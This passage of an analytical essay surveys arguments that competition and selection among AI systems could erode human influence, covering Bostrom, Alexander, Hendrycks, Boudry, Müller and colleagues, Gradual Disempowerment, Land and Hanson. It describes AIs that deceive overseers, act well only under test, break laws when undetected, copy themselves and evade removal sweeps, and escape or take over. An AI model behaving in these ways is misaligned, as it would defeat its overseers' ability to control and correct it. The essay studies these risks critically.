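Alexander discusses a similar case, which shows that the children must also inherit a way of life for high fertility to spread it. The Quiverfull movement, made up of Christians who try to have as many children as possible, has calculated that a group with 2% of the population and eight children per couple would grow to about half of the population within three generations if everyone else had two. This is correct if the children stay in the movement. But according to the movement's own literature, 80% of very religious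 children leave the church as adults. If only a fifth of the eight stay, each couple is replaced by 1.6 members, and the movement shrinks.

Uploads would remove this protection along with the biological one. A copy is an adult from its first moment and has all of its original's opinions. If a population of uploads doubled every week, it would grow tenfold in less than four weeks, so even an economy that grew tenfold every year would fall far behind. Any state that guaranteed an income to every copy would soon go bankrupt. Settling other planets would not help for long, because the resources within reach grow only as a power of time while the population grows exponentially. Income would fall until uploads could not afford to make more copies, as the economist Thomas Malthus expected of human populations. Other kinds of AI might have a similar effect. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper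 on how people might lose influence to AI, cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on whether AI that replaces labour and multiplies quickly could price people out of basic necessities.

### Losing everything, or only losing share

Eudaemonic agents could lose in two ways. Rivals could gradually take what the eudaemonic agents own until those agents die out, which is how competition between species usually ends. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, like the slower bacteria in the broth, but with a shrinking share of the world's population and wealth.

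Bostrom calls both outcomes disasters. Even if the law protected everything that eudaemonic agents already owned, their rivals would reach the unclaimed resources of space first and use them for nothing worthwhile. His judgement depends on the view that a galaxy full of flourishing is vastly better than one flourishing planet, which not everyone shares. Someone who mainly wants their own community to live well and continue might find the second outcome acceptable, and could settle for secure property rights.

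### Changing what wins

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies, and the more obvious is to stop unwanted variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, and engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine so that any random change destroyed it. But new kinds of agent also arise when people combine modules, add new abilities, grow up or meet new ideas, and nobody can predict all the results. Ruling them out might require a society that bans experiment and never changes, which he finds undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Prevention would require removing them from the starting population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. So prevention can only play a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile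 to human values.

The other remedy is to change the fitness function, the rule that determines how well each type does. Laws and institutions already strongly influence who prospers. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Banning outsourcing would be wasteful, since it is the most efficient way to do many jobs. The policy isn't meant to eliminate all other types. Unfeeling robots that own property and pay taxes could leave eudaemonic agents with a smaller share of a much larger total.

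A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the wealth of outsourcers grows by 5% a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 3%. Without intervention, the eudaemonic share falls towards zero. Now suppose the state takes a fraction $\tau$ of the outsourcers' wealth each year, after growth, and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. If their share of all wealth is $s$, it stays constant when

$$1.05\,\tau = 0.02\,s$$

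The tax has to be about 0.95% a year to hold the eudaemonic share at half, but only 0.19% to hold it at a tenth. If the share falls, the same tax pays more to each remaining eudaemonic agent, so the share recovers. Within one jurisdiction, then, a fairly small tax can offset a permanent disadvantage.

### Why a free market would not do it unaided

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value eudaemonic lives will spend enough on living them without intervention. The argument against intervening is that governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more, so perhaps no one needs to intervene here either.

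Property rights may fail because agents that grow very powerful could rob the others in a coup, gradually through small thefts, or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. The others could rob them too, but he expects the more productive side to come out ahead.

Eudaemonic agents may also lose their values over time. If some occasionally change their minds, or have offspring who do, an equal number of converts must replace them to keep the group from shrinking. If just 1% of each generation leaves and nobody returns, half the population is gone after 69 generations. As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests a pact in which people authorise someone they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, to reverse any change to their minds that they would not have approved beforehand.

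His third reason is probably the strongest of the three, because it would hold even if property were secure and values were stable. Suppose a million people all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each knows that their contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and eudaemonic agents disappear even though all million would have preferred that everyone contribute. This is an ordinary free-rider problem, of a kind that governments often solve with taxes.

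### Why a local power would lose

Bostrom argues that if a single country adopted all these policies, competition would simply continue between countries. Unless the policies happened to maximize its productivity, the country would grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about productivity. In the long run it would become marginal, die out or give up its policies. It might give them up early, because a government that foresees defeat has reason to change course.

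We can extend the model above to show how long this takes. Suppose the country starts with half the world's wealth and faces a rival made up entirely of outsourcers, whose wealth grows by 5% a year.

| Eudaemonic share the country maintains | Its growth per year | Time until it holds 1% of world wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0% | 480 years |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2,400 years |
| 1% | 4.98% | 24,000 years |

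The country's share falls, as he predicts, and it could fall much faster than the table suggests. If uploads achieved in a day the growth that now takes a year, 480 years would become 16 months. The decline would also be faster if the country's outsourcers could move abroad to escape the tax. But the country's wealth grows in every row, and the country loses everything only if the rival can use its larger economy to mount a successful attack.

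Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since a power with no outside competitors can be less productive than it might be without being outcompeted. It would also have to settle its internal conflicts well enough that no faction could overturn its constitution. Whether such an order would last is a separate question. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a permanent global tyranny and says that even if only a singleton could prevent the disaster, it would not follow that people should try to create one now.

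### Does it have to be a singleton?

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this conclusion in a passage he labels a detour. He imagines a general war over resources and asks whether the less efficient eudaemonic agents would have to die out. In ecology, when two species need the same resources, the less efficient one usually disappears. But advanced agents, unlike plants, might be able to scan one another's minds and control their own motives, and so commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Coalitions would then compete for members. Some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the side that went on to win, and its members could never break the agreement.

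If this is possible, a less efficient group can survive even with no authority above it, provided it has something worth bargaining for when alliances form. This is a serious qualification, but it offers limited comfort, because agents that joined the losing side would get nothing and those with little to offer would get poor terms. Such bargains also depend on commitments that others can check. Assadi doubts that AI systems will necessarily find this easy. He argues that if they resemble today's neural networks, their own code may be no clearer to them than human brains are to humans.

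Bostrom answers that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, so the war would be a wasteful way to reach the same result. This reply saves his conclusion by relying on a broad definition of "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a world republic, a dictatorship and an all-powerful machine as singletons, but also a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, and even a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. All of these can solve global coordination problems. If that is what the word means, the claim that only a singleton could prevent the disaster is close to saying that only global coordination can solve a global coordination problem.

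The argument does not establish that only a world government or a single ruling machine could overrule competition, though the claim would be much more informative if it meant that. Assadi admits that the boundary between world government and strong coordination among many powers is fuzzy. He is not sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s. Bostrom says a singleton has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A treaty that limited only how fast anyone could copy minds would fall well short of that, but it might remove the most dangerous form of competition.

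Strong defensive advantage is a clearer exception, because it involves no coordination. If the country in the table could easily defend its territory against any attacker, it could keep its policies for as long as it liked. It would still lose the race for unclaimed resources, and Bostrom would still call that a disaster. But a eudaemonic society would survive in a world with many powers. His argument therefore supports the conclusion that a slower-growing power needs either protection from its rivals or an agreement that binds them. A singleton could provide both, but it is not the only possible source of either.

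### Alexander and the four restraints

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in his 2014 essay. He borrows the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for competition that nobody controls. In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

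Human societies have not ended up like this, and he offers four explanations:

- **Spare resources.** People today are like the first rats on the island, or like the sea creatures that find a dead whale on the ocean floor and briefly have more than they can eat.
- **Physical limits.** Even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves eat and sleep, and even the keenest parents can have only about one baby every nine months.
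- **Competition to please people.** A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot cut wages too far or its workers will leave. Politicians similarly have to win votes.
- **Coordination.** Governments, professions, friendships and customs punish people who gain at everyone's expense.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Copying minds would use up the spare resources. Drugs could reduce the need for sleep, and robots don't need sleep at all. Once robots pick the coffee, the plantation's owner has no reason to care what the former workers want, and without wages those workers cannot matter as customers either. Better propaganda would let politicians win votes without serving voters. Untraceable markets and other new tools could put some activities beyond any government's control. If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable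 than any human, held most of the world's power, nobody could coordinate against it.

The argument is most convincing about the coffee workers, because employers and states have so far needed people. Kaczynski's case against immortality is persuasive for the same reason. The argument is weaker on coordination. Alexander says that technology could greatly improve it, and he gives little reason to think that the damage will outweigh the help. Better information would also help customers discover, for instance, that a plantation was using a poisonous pesticide. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply by the blogger Artir Kel, adds that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish.

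### Friendly AI as the cure

Alexander also considers a local solution. A country could build a "walled garden", banning dangerous research and making business serve human interests. Because its neighbours would do neither, it would have to join the race, lose it, or spend more and more on its wall. He infers that human values need a "Gardener" over the whole universe. Carlsmith identifies this Gardener with Bostrom's singleton.

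A human ruler could not easily overrule competition. Real monarchs depend on generals and officials who can replace them, so they don't fit Alexander's description of a monarch as someone who has already won every competition and has no incentive to sacrifice anything. A superintelligence might not depend on anyone. Alexander expects that once people can build a machine smarter than themselves, it will design a smarter one, and so on, so quickly that the leading system can permanently suppress all rivals. If that system has human values, those values can survive without giving it a competitive advantage.

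Kaczynski treats Friendly AI as one more plan that competition will defeat, but Alexander thinks it could make the fifth premise false, because an AI with no equals could stop the process. He calls the choice between chaos and the risk of a Stalin a really hard problem. Carlsmith thinks that Alexander has accepted a substantial part of that risk by the end of the essay. Carlsmith also points out that Alexander's case depends on unsettled questions of fact, such as how uncompetitive goodness is and how well beings smarter than humans would coordinate without a ruler.

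### The cure has to be built during the race

Until the Gardener exists, its builders are competitors like everyone else. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and needs a year of extra work to make sure that its AI will keep human values. If it takes the year, a careless rival finishes first, so a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that racing through a period in which AI rapidly improves itself leaves time for only the easiest problems, because people have to go slowly both to notice problems and to solve them.

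Alexander says that humanity would be "super-doomed" if several competitors reached superintelligence together, and he hopes that one will leap so far ahead that this cannot happen. But the faster the leap, the less time anyone has to check the winner's values. A slower leap would allow more checking but would probably leave several systems in competition. Developers who expect the winner to take everything also have more reason to hurry.

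Getting the values right once is not enough either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among AI systems and suggests that human control can establish alignment, meaning AI behaviour that serves people, but cannot guarantee that alignment persists after the control ends. Being ahead of its rivals would not protect a system from this, though eliminating them might. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that developers may also design a single powerful system as if no other actors existed, although it has to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms as soon as they release it.

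The cure therefore probably requires some coordination before it can provide any. The early agreement could be much more modest than a singleton, which makes this requirement less circular than it sounds. It would have to bind only those able to build such a machine, and only until they had done the work carefully. If everyone in the example took the extra year, the leader would still be six months ahead. AI might also help them reach a deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI delegates could negotiate with full access to each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. But each side would have to trust the delegates, so this method would be useful only after developers had solved part of the problem that the race leaves them too little time to solve.

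## The argument applied to AI: selection among systems and the loss of human influence

Even if several developers learn to build AIs that do what their makers intend, other people will build AIs too, and customers, armies and rival firms will decide which ones spread. Hendrycks argues that this selection will favour AIs with traits that are bad for people, however careful some developers are. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence even if AIs behave well. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people, and they may stop once machines can do everything people do in them.

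### What spreads among AIs

Hendrycks expects many AIs rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Developers usually base a new AI on an older one, or at least reuse its design and training data. Some AIs also attract more users and imitators than others. So Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks thinks selection will be strong if AIs change quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if firms or nations compete hard.

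In one of his examples, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so he expects it to do better. The size of its advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $5 million if nobody notices and costs $100 million if somebody does. It pays on average only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 21. An AI that can judge the odds will obey the law whenever detection is likelier than that, so strict enforcement can remove its advantage. It will do worse than the law-abiding AI only if it misjudges the odds or if customers will pay more for an AI they can trust.

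Hendrycks therefore doubts that punishment can remove such traits from a population of flexible agents. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, but both survive because people inclined to them often behave well when someone is watching.

No AI has to intend any of this. If a company can easily switch off one AI but relies on another for its daily operations, it will probably keep the second one longer. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI means it to. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense without having any concept of humans. Even a tractor that replaced farm workers would count. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AIs, but showing that they will deceive their overseers or seize power takes a further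 argument.

### Why they might not be kind to us

Hendrycks considers whether selection could make AIs helpful to people, as it often makes animals helpful to one another. He goes through the usual explanations of altruism and finds that most of them would not extend to AIs helping humans.

Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and an AI that surpassed people at everything might have as little to gain from cooperating with us. Economists would object that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at every task, because the better side can spend its time on what it does best. But this benefit guarantees only that human work has some price, which could be less than the cost of keeping a human alive.

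Kinship follows a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

Here $c$ is what the helper loses, $b$ is what the relative gains, and $r$ is how closely related they are. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so selection favours helping only if the relative gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Two identical copies of an AI would have an $r$ of 1, so selection could favour one making great sacrifices for the other. Between an AI and a human, $r$ is roughly zero.

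Group selection, in which groups whose members help each other outcompete other groups, has a similar limitation. A group of AIs would gain by including people only if people contributed something. Competition between groups also tends to make them vicious to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop but attack other troops.

Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent AIs would work out what is right and do it. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI, for instance, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and that other minds could enjoy more happiness with the same resources.

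If these arguments are right, selection is unlikely to make AI systems kind to humans by accident. Whether designers could build in that kindness and preserve it remains an open question.

### Remedies, and who would adopt them

Hendrycks has no single solution, so he proposes several safeguards with different weaknesses, which he compares to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. He starts with the goals that developers reward. Rewards can encourage harmful behavior, as in the story of a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then started pushing children in. To avoid giving an AI one rigid goal, developers could have it simulate a "moral parliament". If they thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be right, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30% each, the theories would get delegates in those proportions. The Kantian delegates might agree to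 prioritize human wellbeing if the utilitarian delegates promised not to replace humanity.

An AI trained with good rewards could still behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. He therefore suggests both tools for inspecting an AI's inner workings and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions. Making an AI honest about its plans would give only limited protection, because it could sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

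Even well-designed AIs can produce bad results together, so he also proposes institutions. Cooperating AIs could form a "Leviathan" that stops any one of them from seizing power, much as human groups have banded together against bullies. This fails if one AI is stronger than the others combined, and the coalition might turn on people. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and advises withholding legal rights from AIs for several decades, because rights would limit people's control over which AIs spread.

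The proposals for individual AIs depend on the proposals for institutions, because a rival can leave out a conscience that makes an AI slower or more cautious. Hendrycks gives the example of military commanders who think that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control. They may accept that risk if they think refusing means certain defeat. Only an agreement that also binds the enemy would change their choice, so Hendrycks calls for unprecedented cooperation between nations and between companies.

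### Wild animals or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". Breeding spaniels counts as natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but most of the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where no intelligent agent chooses the parents. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from reproducing.

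They distinguish domesticated populations from wild ones by who controls reproduction. By this test today's AIs are domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. They also draw on later work by Godfrey-Smith, who treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, to argue that AI is far from a typical Darwinian population. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow ideas from one another's products, and, most importantly, those who select among the systems have some foresight.

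Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed lethal AIs, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

Hendrycks partly anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he says that the people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive alive, regulators set standards, and a serious failure can ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, and that engineers understand AI less well. But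 they note that people bred tame dogs long before anyone knew about DNA.

The aviation example works because passengers are on board when a plane crashes. They have put much less pressure on airlines to cut carbon emissions, which mostly harm other people. An AI that served its owner perfectly but harmed everyone else would be more like the emissions. The domestication reply is therefore convincing against the claim that market competition will, by default, give AIs an animal's drive to survive and dominate. It is less convincing as a reason to expect a good outcome, because the breeders are also competing and may not breed for what everyone else needs.

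### Breeding for intelligence

The argument resumed in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warn about AI systems that can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human direction. The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and wild animals, but they find breeding AI less reassuring than breeding animals. Their main reason, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that farmers have selected animals for traits that don't weaken human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may help an AI deceive people and escape.

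In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades. The machines now easily beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. But skill at chess wouldn't help a machine escape control the way skill at persuading people or breaking into computers could.

His better reply is that an AI system that can escape won't necessarily try to. He argues that a desire for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that evolved creatures have fixed drives tied to their own survival, while the "goals" of AI systems are narrow targets that depend on context. When a language model appears to deceive someone, he thinks it is imitating the human writing it learned from. That may be right, though he admits that even imitation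 can be worrying, and a convincing imitation of a schemer could do much of the damage that a real one would.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody has central control over AIs that anyone can download and modify. A company may select for docility, but other people can select the same system for virality or for attacking computers. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders shaped dogs too, and that their differing tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one dangerous type. He compares AIs bred to hold people's attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He says the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. This is a fair point about causes, but if cigarettes count as domesticated, calling AIs domesticated gives little reassurance that they will be safe.

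In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeders of complex AIs will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI fails disastrously once in a million uses, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand disasters. Boudry grants that selecting on behaviour alone carries risks, and points out that breeders of plants and animals always worked this way. But developers can put millions of copies of a flawed AI to work within a week, much faster than growers could spread a potato that turned out to be poisonous.

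### If AIs escape

Both sides agree that AIs that copied themselves without human supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and expect that many generations of competition for computing power and other resources would then produce the traits Hendrycks fears. Müller and colleagues think feral AIs may be close, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so.

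Imperfect attempts to remove such AIs would favour the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a security program deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each sweep but only 90% of evasive ones. If both kinds copy themselves equally fast between sweeps, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows tenfold with each sweep. Evasive copies that start as one in a million make up half the population after six sweeps. They still die out unless the survivors multiply at least tenfold between sweeps, so frequent sweeps can work even when they miss some copies.

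Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, while AIs that could run their own power stations and chip factories would not need people and would be competitors instead. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction. He answers that feral AIs, unlike early human hunters, would face opponents as clever as themselves, which assumes that the tame AIs stay tame and remain as capable as the feral ones.

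The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators first need a way to measure when a system becomes able to evolve. They propose assessing the whole system an AI operates in, not just the model, because a harmless model could be part of a system that copies and modifies itself.

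### Losing influence to obedient machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI obeyed its owner. People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because those institutions need them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kaczynski and Alexander both saw that workers lose protection when nobody needs their work. The paper adds an account of how the same thing could happen in culture and government, and why losing influence in one area would make it harder to keep in the others.

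**The economy.** Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work, that pay goes to the owners of AI, and people without wages stop mattering as customers, like the coffee workers in Alexander's example. Employers would have strong reasons to switch, since AI can work without rest, it costs little to copy, and governments regulate and tax it less heavily than human labour. Expecting the switch also speeds it up, because fewer people train for jobs that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

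In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early part of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages might therefore hide the danger, so that voters see little reason to act until they have already lost much of their bargaining power.

People could still live comfortably on a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy, unless AIs outbid them for things that growth cannot easily supply, such as land and energy. Suppose people's incomes rise by 2% a year and the price of land by 5%. After 50 years, their incomes will be 2.7 times as high but will buy less than a quarter as much land. Food and housing might become unaffordable even if entertainment and medicine were almost free.

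**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers usually weakened itself, because their community lost out to others, and this somewhat limited the harm ideas could do. AIs can increasingly write, recommend and read material, so a harmful idea might spread even if its believers did not prosper. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online radicalisation, but such an idea could spread too fast for them to learn to resist it.

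The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and online posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This behaviour did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, which is the kind of domestication Boudry describes. The example shows that machines can help a pattern spread, but it doesn't show that people are unable to stop one they dislike. Patterns that people enjoy would be harder to stop, such as AI companions that are more patient and affectionate than most friends.

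**States.** Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence helped make states more responsive to them. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and political rights. Even autocracies had to invest in their people, which the paper counts among the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines for its army and police would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

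A state that no longer needed its citizens would not necessarily stop caring about them. Norway's government has earned huge sums from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and Norway remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians for nearly everything else. Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of one incentive, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if all the incentives disappeared.

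### Why the parts fail together

The most important claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people's defences against losing influence would weaken at the same time. If the economy alone stopped needing people, a democratic state could tax the machines and share out the proceeds. If a government became oppressive, citizens could strike or refuse to pay taxes, and a healthy culture could rouse them to do either.

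Suppose voters want a tax on AI labour to give everyone an income. The companies that would pay it control a growing share of the country's wealth, and they spend some of it on lobbying and persuading the public. The government gets most of its revenue from those companies and worries that they will move abroad. Voters hear about the proposal mainly through news that AIs write and select. If the tax fails, voters can go on strike, but this stops nothing because nobody needs their work. When the next proposal comes up, the companies are richer and the voters are weaker.

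This is plausible, but it describes a tendency without showing how fast it would operate. People start with all the votes and nearly all the property. If they passed strong protections early, while employers and governments still needed people, the cycle might never begin. Much depends on whether they would see the danger in time and could act together.

### Would faithful advisers save us?

AI itself could help here. If everyone had an AI adviser that was loyal, honest and better at forecasting than any economist, it would presumably warn them that something was going wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that people might be unable to stop the problem even if they noticed it, because whoever resisted the pressure to replace humans would lose out to others.

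A company director's situation shows the difficulty most clearly. Her adviser tells her, truthfully, that replacing her staff will contribute very slightly to a future that almost nobody wants, and that keeping them will bankrupt the company. A loyal adviser will therefore probably recommend replacing the staff. A million other directors receive the same advice, so good advice alone does not free them from the multipolar trap.

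A good adviser would then suggest an agreement under which all the companies slowed down together, and it could negotiate with the other advisers far more easily than people can. If everyone loses by continuing, that is a serious reason for hope. But some people would gain, at least for a few decades, including many owners of AI companies. Their advisers would be just as loyal, would probably be better because the owners could afford more, and could help them block the agreement. Aligned AI therefore helps people get what they want in proportion to the power they already have, and it protects the majority best if the majority uses it before losing its wages and political influence.

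The paper's worst outcome, in which humanity as a whole loses power and perhaps dies out, requires the owners to lose control too. The paper argues that they might, because AI labour could become too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise, and owners who insisted on supervising it would fall behind those who did not. If some owners kept control, the result would be a permanent oligarchy, which would be terrible for most people but would leave some humans able to change course.

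## Land, Hanson and others: the winners of competition may be worth having

Most of the writers discussed so far assume that a future decided by competition would be bad. Nick Land, Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Beren Millidge each reject that assumption, for very different reasons.

Any view of this kind combines a forecast about what will spread with a judgement that the result is worth having. Bostrom separates the two by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. He suspects that many people would reject the idea that the fittest deserve to win if it were stated openly, yet half believe it in the form of deference to the "natural order". A defender of competition therefore has to explain what is good about the winners besides their having won.

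### Land on capital and intelligence

Land is the best-known defender of accelerationism, which in his version holds that nobody can or should restrain the growth of capitalism and technology. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he contrasts two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when it gets too warm. Capitalism runs on positive feedback, because commerce pays for machines and the machines produce more to sell. He treats technology and economics as almost the same thing. In an extract from his essay *Teleoplexy*, published by Urbanomic, he explains that capital grows when people divert resources from immediate consumption into better tools. As more of those tools do the thinking, the growth of capital and the growth of intelligence become one process. It has no purpose except its own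 growth, and Land calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

He also gives a reason to think nobody will stop it. Decisions take time, and the faster events move, the less time institutions have to make them. By the time people agree there is a problem, it is too late to act. This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not show that the process will continue for ever. Land himself illustrates runaway change with a hydrogen bomb, in which one nuclear reaction sets off another, but a bomb soon runs out of fuel.

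Land's objection to Friendly AI is more philosophical. The project relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could serve human values, but it could just as well devote itself to making paperclips. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land describing the thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that a mind's goals come from outside its thinking.

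Land denies this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities, because these help with nearly every goal. Land thinks such drives are the only real goals, and that every apparent final value in nature is an exaggerated form of something useful. He considers the idea of a superintelligence held to human goals confused, because it would be able to rethink everything except the instructions of the less intelligent creatures that built it.

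Defenders of orthogonality already accept Omohundro's point. An AI that wants to make paperclips will want power because power helps it make them, so it has no reason to abandon that goal for power. A value that arose because it was useful can also still be an end in itself. Parental love evolved because it spread genes, but parents who learn this do not stop loving their children.

Land's better argument is that an AI devoted entirely to improving itself will outcompete one that holds back for the sake of some other goal. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and someone who accepts it could still conclude that people should prevent such AIs from being built.

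To show that the outcome is also right, Land adapts Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also lead him to change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land argues that refusing it would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to trust something other than intelligence to tell him what is right. The argument has some force, since people do revise their values by thinking and are often glad that they did. But Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would regard as improvements. Land's argument also requires moral truths that a better mind would discover and act on. Without them, the new Gandhi's values would only be different, not better. Even if such truths exist, there is no particular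 reason to expect a process that aims only at its own growth to follow them.

### Obeying Gnon or capturing it

Land and his circle use the name "Gnon", the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God", for the reality that punishes whoever ignores it. niplav's *Rationalist Gods* quotes Land's 2013 line, "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed." The name lets believers and atheists agree about the punishment without settling who inflicts it. For example, a state that spends more than it can ever raise will go bankrupt, however admirable its ideals. Land advises complying with Gnon. He holds that nature has produced complex and well-adapted things only by killing off enormous numbers of failures, and that any population spared this culling degenerates.

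A blogger from the same circle, who wrote as Nyan Sandwich, proposed capturing Gnon instead. He divided Gnon into four forces, namely economic competition, war, biological evolution and the spread of ideas. They helped make people what they are, but could also harm them. He wanted a society that put them under deliberate human control, within the limits reality sets. Alexander replies that both plans fail, and that Nyan's society would be one more walled garden with competitors outside.

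The advice to comply with reality is hard to dispute but also hard to apply. Courts, treaties and taxes are as much a part of reality as famine is, so a government that enforces a limit on competition is not defying nature. Whether the limit will hold is a practical question, and the idea of Gnon does not help to answer it. The claim about killing is also too strong. Engineers and scientists improve things by testing many ideas and discarding most of them, usually without killing anyone.

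### Hanson's defence of competition

Hanson thinks that people today live in a "dreamtime", a short period of unusual wealth in which they can hold beliefs and values that do little for their survival. In a passage quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, he argues that it cannot last. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, while our galaxy has about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. The growth factor would pass 10<sup>70</sup> after about 23,000 years. Like Bostrom, he expects the fastest-growing groups to grow faster than the economy until incomes fall close to subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

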